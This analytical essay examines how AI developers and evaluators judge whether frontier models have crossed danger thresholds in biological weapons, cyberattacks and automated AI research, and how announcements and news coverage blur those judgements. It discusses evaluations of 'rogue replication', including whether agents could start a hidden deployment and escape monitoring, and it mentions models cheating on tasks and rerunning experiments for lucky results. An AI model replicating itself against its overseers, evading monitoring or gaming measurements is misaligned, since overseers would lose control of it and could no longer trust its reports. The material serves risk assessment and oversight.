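| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet. But Anthropic would have considered the result notable only if procedures had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, and no participant wrote a procedure without any. If the 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely, about 15% of procedures would have none at an average of 1.8, compared with fewer than 1% at the actual average of 4.3. Procedures written with Mythos Preview had fewer critical failures than those written with Opus 4.6, but the improvement makes little difference to the number that would work.

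These groups were also too small for fine comparisons between models. Opus 4.6 is newer and generally more capable than Opus 4.5, yet the biologists using it made more critical errors than those using Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 group had three days to use their 16 hours, while the Opus 4.5 group had four, which may explain part of the difference.

In a second trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Expert graders did not consider any plan both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also found the results similar to those for earlier models.

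Anthropic wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passes CB-1, and it applied the safeguards anyway, so the status for that threshold is "cannot be ruled out". Mythos Preview's status for CB-2 is "judged not crossed". Neither finding led to the restricted release, which Anthropic's framework did not require.

### A closer judgement for Mythos 5

Anthropic had rewritten CB-2 by June, when it assessed Claude Mythos 5. A model now crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to novel weapons. With such a model, a well-resourced team could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

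The new wording is clearer about who could do what, but it also seems harder to meet. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 can probably accelerate expert teams developing novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That sounds much like significant help, so Mythos 5 might well have crossed CB-2 as worded in April. Before assessing Mythos 5, the company had announced that it intended to change the wording, so it is less likely to have moved the threshold to suit the new model. Still, "did not cross CB-2" refers to different definitions in April and June, and a comparison of the two models should mention this.

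The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 could replace specialists came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

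With six pairs, this is suggestive at best. If all the pairs were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. The result is consistent with Anthropic's view that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But Anthropic describes no pairs working without the model, so the exercise does not show how large that advantage would have been. The working-day figures are also estimates.

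Other results pointed the other way. Five teams of three non-specialists planned a catastrophic biological attack with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps. Expert testers found that the model rarely produced original ideas, favored complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and sometimes carried out plans after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic could not test any of the model's designs in a laboratory.

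Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model was near the threshold and might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. It therefore restricted advanced biology in Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, even though it had judged the threshold not crossed.

Interpreting the scores from an automated test can still require judgement. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below both Mythos Preview's 0.81 and the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps worth points, rather than to reduced capability. This explanation is plausible, but a reader who saw only the scores would have concluded that Mythos 5 was less capable.

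In July, Anthropic said only that it would *treat* Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In September, it judged that the next model, Mythos 5.1, "has CB-1 capabilities" but falls short of CB-2. Taken literally, these statements mean that Anthropic went from being unable to rule out CB-1 capabilities to judging that a model has them, though the change in wording may just be loose drafting.

In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers examined the public evidence and agreed that the model probably does not cross CB-2, but they were less satisfied with the process. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human evaluations, and only three assessed help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that people attempting the RNA task had two to ten times the resources given to the model, so its score may understate its ability. They were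 most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks. By contrast, OpenAI had an outside non-profit, SecureBio, test Astra's biological abilities before release.

When a judgment about the threshold depends this much on the company's own experts, independent review matters more than another automated score. Without that review, "Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold" is accurate, but "the model has not crossed the threshold" is too strong.

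### Whether an earlier model could already do it

Comparison with an earlier model can help determine whether a new model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, so if Mythos Preview had not crossed a threshold, Opus 4.8 probably had not either. This reasoning works only if the newer model is no stronger in the relevant field.

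Second, they determine whether the danger is new, because an earlier model may already have met the threshold's definition. The best-documented dispute about this concerns Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws, which is separate from its ability to exploit them.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws looks strong at first. After its release, the 21 organisations in Epoch AI's count disclosed a far larger number of serious flaws than before. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that advanced models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but these included OpenAI's models.

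However, spending on the search rose at the same time, through Anthropic's credits and OpenAI's programme for defenders. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws, so Epoch AI could not say how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview's ability.

A fairer test would run old and new models on the same code with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, came fairly close to doing this. Their code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and several AI tools had reportedly scanned it before Mythos Preview did. The new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This is evidence against a large leap, but curl may have had few flaws left, in which case even a much better model would have found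 little.

AISLE, a security start-up, tested older or weaker models on flaws that Mythos Preview had found. It claims that even some small, freely downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. That makes it harder to argue that only Mythos Preview could understand them. But recognising a known flaw is usually easier than finding it in a large program, where a model must also avoid flagging thousands of sound pieces of code. Mythos Preview's clearest advantages in that search may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

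The evidence on building exploits is much stronger because it includes comparisons of models on the same tasks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in tests that mostly measure this skill, and it far outperformed previous models at turning known Firefox flaws into working attacks. Spending by Anthropic's partners cannot explain those results.

Sceptics are probably right that AI could already find many serious flaws before Mythos Preview, but this does not make the model harmless. An attacker needs both to find a flaw and to exploit it. If earlier models could find flaws but rarely exploit them, a model that can do both can create a new danger even if it is no better at finding them.

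## When the trend is evidence about the threshold

Trend claims and threshold claims need separate checks, but a trend can be evidence about a threshold. It can indicate that a distant danger will probably stay distant for some months, or that a crossing is near. A few thresholds are defined by the speed of progress, so checking them includes checking whether the trend has changed. Each of these inferences needs a premise beyond the trend itself.

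### Distance and speed

In November 2025, METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, for two dangers. One was AI making AI researchers more than ten times faster. The other was "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire the resources to run independently of people and avoid being shut down. METR concluded that both risks were low and would probably stay low through six more months of development. It based these conclusions on the model's 50% time horizon, not on direct tests for either danger. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time.

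The argument has four premises:

1. The model is on trend. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes.
2. The trend will hold for the next six months.
3. Even on an aggressive extrapolation, the time horizon will stay below 20 hours. METR's worst case for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes.
4. A model with a time horizon below 20 hours is very unlikely to cause either danger.

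METR checked the first premise by looking for ways it might have underestimated the model. Counting runs in which the model cheated as successes raised the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes, and dropping seven faulty tasks instead raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Neither change would have affected the conclusion. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it did not verify, including one that the company had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities.

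METR extrapolated cautiously. It resampled its data to get a range of plausible starting points and growth rates, allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had already been using a similar model internally, and took the 97.5th percentile. Starting at the top of the interval, 350 minutes, and doubling every four months gives a similar result.

The fourth premise depends most on judgement. METR reasoned that a tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation, because checking and correcting an AI's code probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. A model that fails half of all 20-hour tasks is not reliable enough for that. METR had also found that models do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Some could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. So METR thought the dangers were very unlikely below 20 hours,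 but they would not necessarily begin at that level.

A little arithmetic shows when the argument fails. The table gives the number of months until a model's successors reach 20 hours.

| Starting time horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h 42 min (METR's estimate) | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 h 50 min (top of METR's interval) | 12 | 7 | 4 |
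| 12 h (an invented later model) | 5 | 3 | 1.5 |

METR's long-run trend is a doubling every seven months, and its more recent trend is a doubling every four months. At either rate, the conclusion holds for six months from both of METR's starting points. It fails for the 12-hour model, even if that model is exactly on trend, because the margin is too small. It also fails if progress suddenly speeds up to a doubling every two months, even from METR's central estimate.

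Trends in AI progress do sometimes break. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures, apparently beginning with the reasoning models of 2024. METR warned that it could not rule out another acceleration from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. It also cautioned that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months.

METR had claimed its margin for six months, and it did not last much longer than that. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), which covers the period to June, describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress takes little effort to verify. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

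This did not show that the dangers had arrived, but METR needed a different argument. It got access to the most capable internal models at four companies and looked at what would happen if a model misbehaved. It concluded that AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR could not have reached that conclusion from a trend line, because it depends on the companies' monitoring as well as on the models' abilities.

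METR also depends more on the companies than it used to. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own.

### Forecasting a crossing

METR found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reassuring in November 2025, but a few weeks later OpenAI based a warning partly on the same model's results. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, OpenAI reported in December that GPT-5 had scored 27% on capture-the-flag hacking exercises in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected later models to continue "on this trajectory" and began planning as though each new one could reach the High threshold in cybersecurity.

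The two assessments are compatible because they concern thresholds at different distances. METR thought automated research and rogue replication were well beyond the model's abilities, while OpenAI thought its next models might reach the High threshold for hacking.

Two scores are weak evidence of a trend, and a percentage cannot keep rising by 49 points every three months. In the formula that links capability to benchmark scores, a rise from 27% to 76% requires a gain of eight to nine index points if the slope is 0.25, but general ability was rising by about four points in that time. The exercises may therefore have had a slope of more than 0.5, or hacking may have been improving faster than general ability. OpenAI could make its forecast without knowing which explanation was right. Under either one, the models would soon pass most of the exercises, and OpenAI could no longer cite failures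 on them as evidence that the models were below High.

The forecast was therefore good evidence that OpenAI would soon be unable to rule out the High level, but much weaker evidence that a model would reach it, because high scores on such exercises are not enough for a High rating. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that the main reason for the warning was the models' ability to work for long periods. He also said that defenders would easily catch the brute-force attacks this made possible.

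In February 2026, OpenAI took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. For planning purposes, OpenAI's earlier forecast had come true, but this was not independent confirmation because OpenAI made both the forecast and the designation. It had issued a similar warning about biology in June 2025, a month before it rated ChatGPT Agent as High.

Preparing early makes sense even when the forecast is uncertain. If safeguards take four months to build and the crossing might come in three, a company that waits for proof of the crossing before it starts building will be at least four months late. If the crossing never comes, a company that prepared early will have spent money on safeguards it did not need.

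### A threshold defined by speed

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the clearest case in which the trend is evidence about a threshold. Under the policy in force in April 2026, a model could meet it either by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by automating research in a way that dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The danger is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and Anthropic meant the threshold to be reached early in that loop.

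Anthropic explained that measuring the overall pace of progress can help rule out AI as a cause of acceleration but can't confirm it. If progress has not accelerated, AI is probably not speeding it up, but any acceleration might instead come from more staff, better tools or more computing power.

Even a straight trend line does not quite rule out a large contribution from AI. Suppose new ideas become harder to find, and progress without AI would have slowed to half its old pace. If AI doubles that slower pace, the line stays straight and AI's contribution is invisible. The line also reflects only what earlier models contributed, so it cannot rule out that the newest model could replace the researchers.

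### Anthropic's four reasons

Claude Mythos Preview was above the trend in Anthropic's capability index, so Anthropic could not use the trend alone to rule out that AI had doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that it had not.

Anthropic first considered what caused the jump. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they confirmed that they had worked without significant help from AI. This is the most direct evidence, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic admitted that, of its reasons, this was the one it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were commercially sensitive.

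Anthropic also pointed out that the index is backward-looking. Earlier models helped build Mythos Preview, so even if AI caused an acceleration, it would have been those models that did so. This is a good reason not to attribute the jump in Mythos Preview's score to Mythos Preview itself, but it is no evidence against the model accelerating the development of its successors. Anthropic had not yet had time to observe that effect.

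The third reason concerned productivity. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them, on average, about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so faster work does not speed up progress by the same factor. Anthropic calculated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain of about 40x.

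Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a true fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 1.75 times, much closer to the threshold. The disagreement is easier to see if the pace of progress is written as a power of productivity:

pace = productivity^e

The exponent e measures how much progress depends on researchers' work. Anthropic's figure of a 40x gain to double the pace of progress implies an e of about 0.19, so a fourfold gain would multiply the pace by only 1.3. Greenblatt's estimate implies an e of about 0.4, so a gain of less than sixfold would double the pace. Neither figure comes from measuring e directly, and e depends heavily on how much a lack of computing power holds researchers back.

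The fourfold figure is doubtful. Anthropic later described the survey as an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses, and warned that quick answers to such a question were unlikely to be reliable. METR had found in early 2025 that AI tools gave experienced programmers little or no productivity benefit, even on short tasks that models could often do at the time.

Some early reports described major discoveries by Mythos Preview, but the discoveries proved smaller when examined. The contributions were real, but sometimes the model had only carried out a person's idea reliably. Anthropic acknowledged some selection bias, since it had followed up on claims of success but had not looked as hard for contributions that people had missed.

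These four reasons concern the pace of progress. Anthropic based its overall conclusion mainly on daily use, in which Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing its researchers. In one case, the model ran about 160 more experiments at the end of a task, mostly rerunning the same code to get a lucky measurement. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

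Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model". The judgement was reasonable given the evidence described, although most of that evidence came from Anthropic's own staff.

### METR's reviews

In May, METR (2026) published a review of the case Anthropic made in its February risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models but not Mythos Preview. METR agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence that had appeared since the report, but did not think the report adequately supported its own conclusion. It criticised the survey for its small sample and question framing, and argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

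That criticism also applies to part of the April argument. Anthropic had treated a large acceleration without broad replacement of researchers as "unlikely by default". By the autumn, a large acceleration looked more likely to happen without that replacement than with it.

Anthropic changed the threshold in July. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the new version, it has two conditions:

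- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
- The acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR found a central estimate of just below two in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding two seemed "plausible". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

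In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold, which METR treats as an early warning. Both can be true because Anthropic designed the threshold to be met before the feedback loop became extreme.

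The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers the pace of progress. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa gives the main estimate from Anthropic's index as 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about benchmark difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

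Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace. Anthropic's newer, unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely, though people outside the company cannot test them.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

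### Whether the threshold has been crossed

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The wording of the threshold matters. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times. That falls short of the April wording, which required AI to cause something like a doubling. The July wording, as Cotra paraphrases it, requires the *overall* pace to double and AI to be a plausible cause, so the same figures come closer to meeting it.

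The baseline for the July threshold is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, but METR compared the current pace with the pace over a period that included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. A faster baseline would make the acceleration smaller.

Cotra also estimated how much more productive researchers would have to be to double the pace of progress. Computing power is still growing at about its old rate, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If those improvements depend equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, the work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Researchers would also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate is tenfold. In October, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

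The formula used earlier shows how much the conclusion depends on the conversion:

| Source of the conversion | Productivity gain needed to double the pace | Pace if the gain is 4x | Pace if the gain is 12x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40x | 1.3x | 1.6x |
| Cotra, November 2026 | about 10x | 1.5x | 2.1x |
| Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos Preview | about 6x | 1.75x | 2.7x |

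Cotra's estimate fits the polls and METR's central figure well, but this agreement is weak support. METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence, and people who feel 12 times faster at work may be wrong. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, so Greenblatt probably doubted that the staff's productivity gains were as large as they reported.

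"Cannot be ruled out" is the most accurate status for this threshold in December 2026. The evidence is stronger than it was for Mythos Preview because METR has examined both the acceleration and its cause. But estimates range from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold, and the public cannot see the evidence that might narrow that range.

### Two invalid shortcuts

To judge whether an on-trend model is safe, we also need to know how far it is from the danger threshold. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was on trend, and METR had good reason to call it low-risk, but GPT-6 Astra was also on trend when OpenAI judged it Critical in cybersecurity.

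The trend may also miss the ability that matters. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Its improvement on Anthropic's index looked ordinary, at only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5, or a little over a month of progress at the old pace. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

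The argument "above trend, so dangerous" also ignores the distance to the threshold. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend in general ability. If the old trend would have reached a danger threshold two years later, a five-month lead leaves 19 months of progress. The lead puts the model over the threshold only if the old trend would have reached it within five months. For most dangers, nobody knows where on the trend line the threshold lies, so we can't tell from the size of the lead whether the model has crossed it.

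## How announcements and news coverage merge the two claims

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's High threshold in cybersecurity. By that afternoon, Fortune had a headline about "unprecedented cybersecurity risks". Journalists were only partly responsible for the lost uncertainty, because OpenAI had already dropped much of it in its own announcements.

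### From a system card to a headline

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) has the most careful wording. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold, but was treating it as High as a precaution because it could not rule that out.

OpenAI based the precaution on a set of tests for each of three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It had studied cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each one required all three skills. For the tests, it set "canary" thresholds, scores that serve as an early warning. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all the thresholds.

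| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercises, professional level | about the same | about the same |
| CVE-Bench: attacks on flawed web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Simulated network break-ins passed | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

Only the break-ins showed a large improvement. The new model passed three scenarios that no earlier model in the comparison had passed. In one, it had to notice that a server was running an altered program, find a copy, work out how the program worked and attack it. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the necessary memory addresses. But a pass required just one success in 16 attempts. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, had also passed nine scenarios, one more than its successor.

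OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), differs from the system card in two ways. In the post, OpenAI "classified" the model as High and expressed a narrower doubt about its abilities. A model can reach High by automating either whole attacks or the discovery and use of important flaws. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it lacked definitive evidence that the model met the threshold at all, but in the post it limited this doubt to whether the model could automate attacks "end-to-end". A reader of the post could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had established that the model could automate the discovery and use of important flaws.

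OpenAI also reported more progress in the launch post than in the card. In the post, it listed a capture-the-flag score of 77.6%, up from 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but in the card it reported "no material change" in peak performance. The scoring probably explains the difference. In the card, a model gets credit for an exercise if any of 12 attempts succeeds, so the score can stay flat while the model becomes more reliable. OpenAI did not explain in the post how it had calculated the 77.6% score.

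Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left out the remaining doubt when he wrote on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Most readers would take "hits" to mean that the model had that level of ability, though it could loosely mean that OpenAI had applied the safeguards for that level. Altman had already announced the level in January, before the system card appeared, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*.

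*OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026), a Fortune story, quoted the caveat from the launch post and correctly explained that a High rating requires safeguards before release. But it also reported that, in OpenAI's view, the model "has crossed a new cybersecurity risk threshold". The headline left out both the caveat and the fact that High is a level on OpenAI's own scale.

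The first half of the headline, about a leap in coding, was a claim about progress, and the evidence for it was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 13 points higher than its predecessor on one programming benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, but less than half a point higher on another, SWE-Bench Pro. Its general ability was about a point below the ECI trend line.

Journalists also changed "capability" to "risk". "High" describes a model's ability, while the risk to the public also depends on safeguards. OpenAI had already made this slip in the same system card, where it wrote that it was treating the model as "High risk" in biology.

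The strongest evidence against calling the model "unprecedented" came from Irregular, which tested it before release. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the model as "materially similar" to the two previous models.

| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

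GPT-5.3-Codex also failed to complete any of Irregular's longer, multi-stage attacks. Two already available models had done about as well on the same tests, though the comparison is imperfect because Irregular ran the new model in OpenAI's coding software and the older ones in Irregular's own. OpenAI included these scores in the system card, but the Fortune article does not mention them.

Irregular's results don't show that OpenAI was wrong to take the precaution. Two models can be almost equally capable and still get different designations if one falls just short of a canary threshold and the next just passes it. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measured with CVE-Bench, and the new model scored only three points higher on that benchmark.

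In December 2025, headlines had similarly understated OpenAI's uncertainty about models it had not yet released. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI wrote that it was planning "as though" each new model could reach High. The Axios headline said new models "likely pose" a high risk. Babu (2025) covered the same post for Reuters under the headline *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose 'High' Cybersecurity Risk*, which omitted "likely".

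### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 started a much larger argument, in which many of the participants were answering different questions.

The sceptics' first point was that few outsiders could test the model. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, guessed in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the model was "probably not as bad as they say". He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who did not doubt some of the results but wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws, and how much people had helped.

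The second point was that finding flaws was not the bottleneck for defenders or attackers. *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a Reuters analysis of May 20 carried by Insurance Journal, quoted a researcher with early access to Mythos Preview who said AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". The hard part was checking the reports, deciding which mattered and fixing the software without breaking it. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, called the model a real technical advance but thought the response went beyond what anyone knew about its effects in practice. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, pointed out that criminals could already carry out ransomware attacks in under an hour, mostly without AI.

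James Lewis argues in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that such a model would mainly benefit less capable states and criminals. He thinks the leading cyber powers, such as Russia, China and the United States, have probably had similar abilities for years, at greater cost, and that the most advanced criminals are already skilled enough without it. He therefore expects a surge in cybercrime but no existential threat.

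Lewis argues in part that the best attackers already succeed so often that a better tool can't help them much. This is true of their success rate, but a better tool could also let them attack more networks. A group that breaks into 90% of the networks it tries can increase its successes by at most a ninth if it attacks the same number, but it could triple them by attacking three times as many. Lewis accepts that cheaper attacks would bring more targets within reach, especially for criminals.

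The best-known version of the alarm came from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes on risks from AI. Its explainer, *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, described the model as able to break into "almost any computer on Earth". Rob Wiblin, who presented it, later withdrew that line and admitted in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that Anthropic had not published enough to support it. Finding serious flaws in a system is also different from combining enough of them to break in, and only the best state hackers had ever shown they could break into iPhones remotely.

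Wiblin defended the rest of the alarm, arguing that the response should depend on how capable the model is and where the trend is heading, rather than how far it is ahead of other models. If GPT-5.5 was just as good, Wiblin argued, there was more reason to worry, because the ability was spreading faster. Wiblin also pointed to Firefox, where security fixes rose from 25 in January to about 65 a month in February and March, when the searchers were using Claude Opus 4.6 with better software around it, and then to 423 in April. Wiblin therefore attributed the increase partly to the new model and partly to the software.

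The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, based its warning on how quickly organisations fix security flaws. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, it cites data showing that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to a confirmed attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. In a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15% applied security updates at least monthly. The averages cover only flaws with a known exploit, so they exaggerate the danger from a typical flaw. But most of the fall came before Mythos Preview, and the argument would hold even if the model were exactly on trend.

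In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treated progress and danger as separate questions. He concluded that the model was not a trend break once you allow for its larger size and the time since the last model, but that AI had "crossed a threshold" at which its hacking abilities were "quite scary". He did, however, consider the ability to effectively train such a large model to be a trend break in itself, and he also saw a break when comparing Claude models only with earlier Claude models.

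Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* gives a view from academics. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, reported that a large fraction of professors in the field thought the model was "pretty much more of the same". That sounds like the opposite of Wiblin's position, but the two are compatible:

| Question | Some of the answers |
|---|---|
| Was the model a break from earlier progress? | Swire's colleagues: mostly not. Epoch AI: yes in building exploits, unclear in finding flaws. Mowshowitz: it depends on the comparison. |
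| Could it do something dangerous? | Wiblin and IAPS: yes. Marcus: probably, but less than the reports suggested. |
| How much more harm would attackers do with it? | Lewis: more crime, little change for leading states. IAPS: possibly more than defenders could handle. |

Some of the quarrel was also about different versions of the model, since early comparisons with GPT-5.5 used a weaker checkpoint.

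One of the two real disagreements that remained was whether Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems. AISI could not determine this because its simulated networks lacked active defenders. Both sides cited its results. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the test was like a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Wiblin thought AISI's results were broadly consistent with Anthropic's claims, though more measured. The GPT-6 Astra models later broke into a better-protected network, which is evidence about the direction of progress but not about Mythos Preview.

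The other question was whether defenders could keep up. Lewis and IAPS both expected attacks to become cheaper and more common, but they disagreed about how much worse this would make an already bad situation. Attacks had not risen sharply by November, which favors the sceptics so far, but only weakly. As Wiblin noted in the spring, a lack of visible disasters could also mean that safeguards were working, attackers were slow to adapt, or most break-ins had not yet come to light.

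Both camps also wanted the government to do more, though this agreement got less attention. Marcus wanted government oversight because the public could not tell justified concern from advertising, and IAPS wanted the US government to build its own capacity to test models because most of the evidence came from developers.

### Five recurring errors

1. Reading a precaution as a finding. On August 10, 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that, "unlike Astra", a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber had only reached High. This implied that Astra had gone beyond High. Three days earlier, OpenAI had written only that it could not rule this out. Axios turned out to be right, but nobody outside the company could have known that in August.

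2. Reading a restricted release as proof. Two days after the Mythos Preview announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) declared that AI had reached a "tipping point" in autonomy and hacking. In support, it offered the fact that companies were now reluctant to release their models. A company's reluctance is some evidence of what it believes, but it can have other causes. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, for example, which would have limited its use anyway. The test results were much better evidence than the decision.

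3. Reading "on trend" as harmless. The Reuters analysis contrasted talk of a looming security crisis with the fact that "comparable capabilities have been available for some time". If so, the danger was older than people thought, but not necessarily smaller. Earlier availability without a disaster would be reassuring only if attackers had made serious use of those capabilities.

4. Reading one domain as all of them. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Marcus argued that Mythos Preview was no giant advance towards general intelligence, partly because it was "not even better at biology" than the last model. One field can't settle that question. The model was above Anthropic's trend in general ability, and its score on a mathematics olympiad was 31 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6's. Even in biology, experts wrote better laboratory procedures with it than with Opus 4.6, although the groups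 were small. In the essay on the April announcement, Marcus made the better point that a system can do harm without being generally intelligent.

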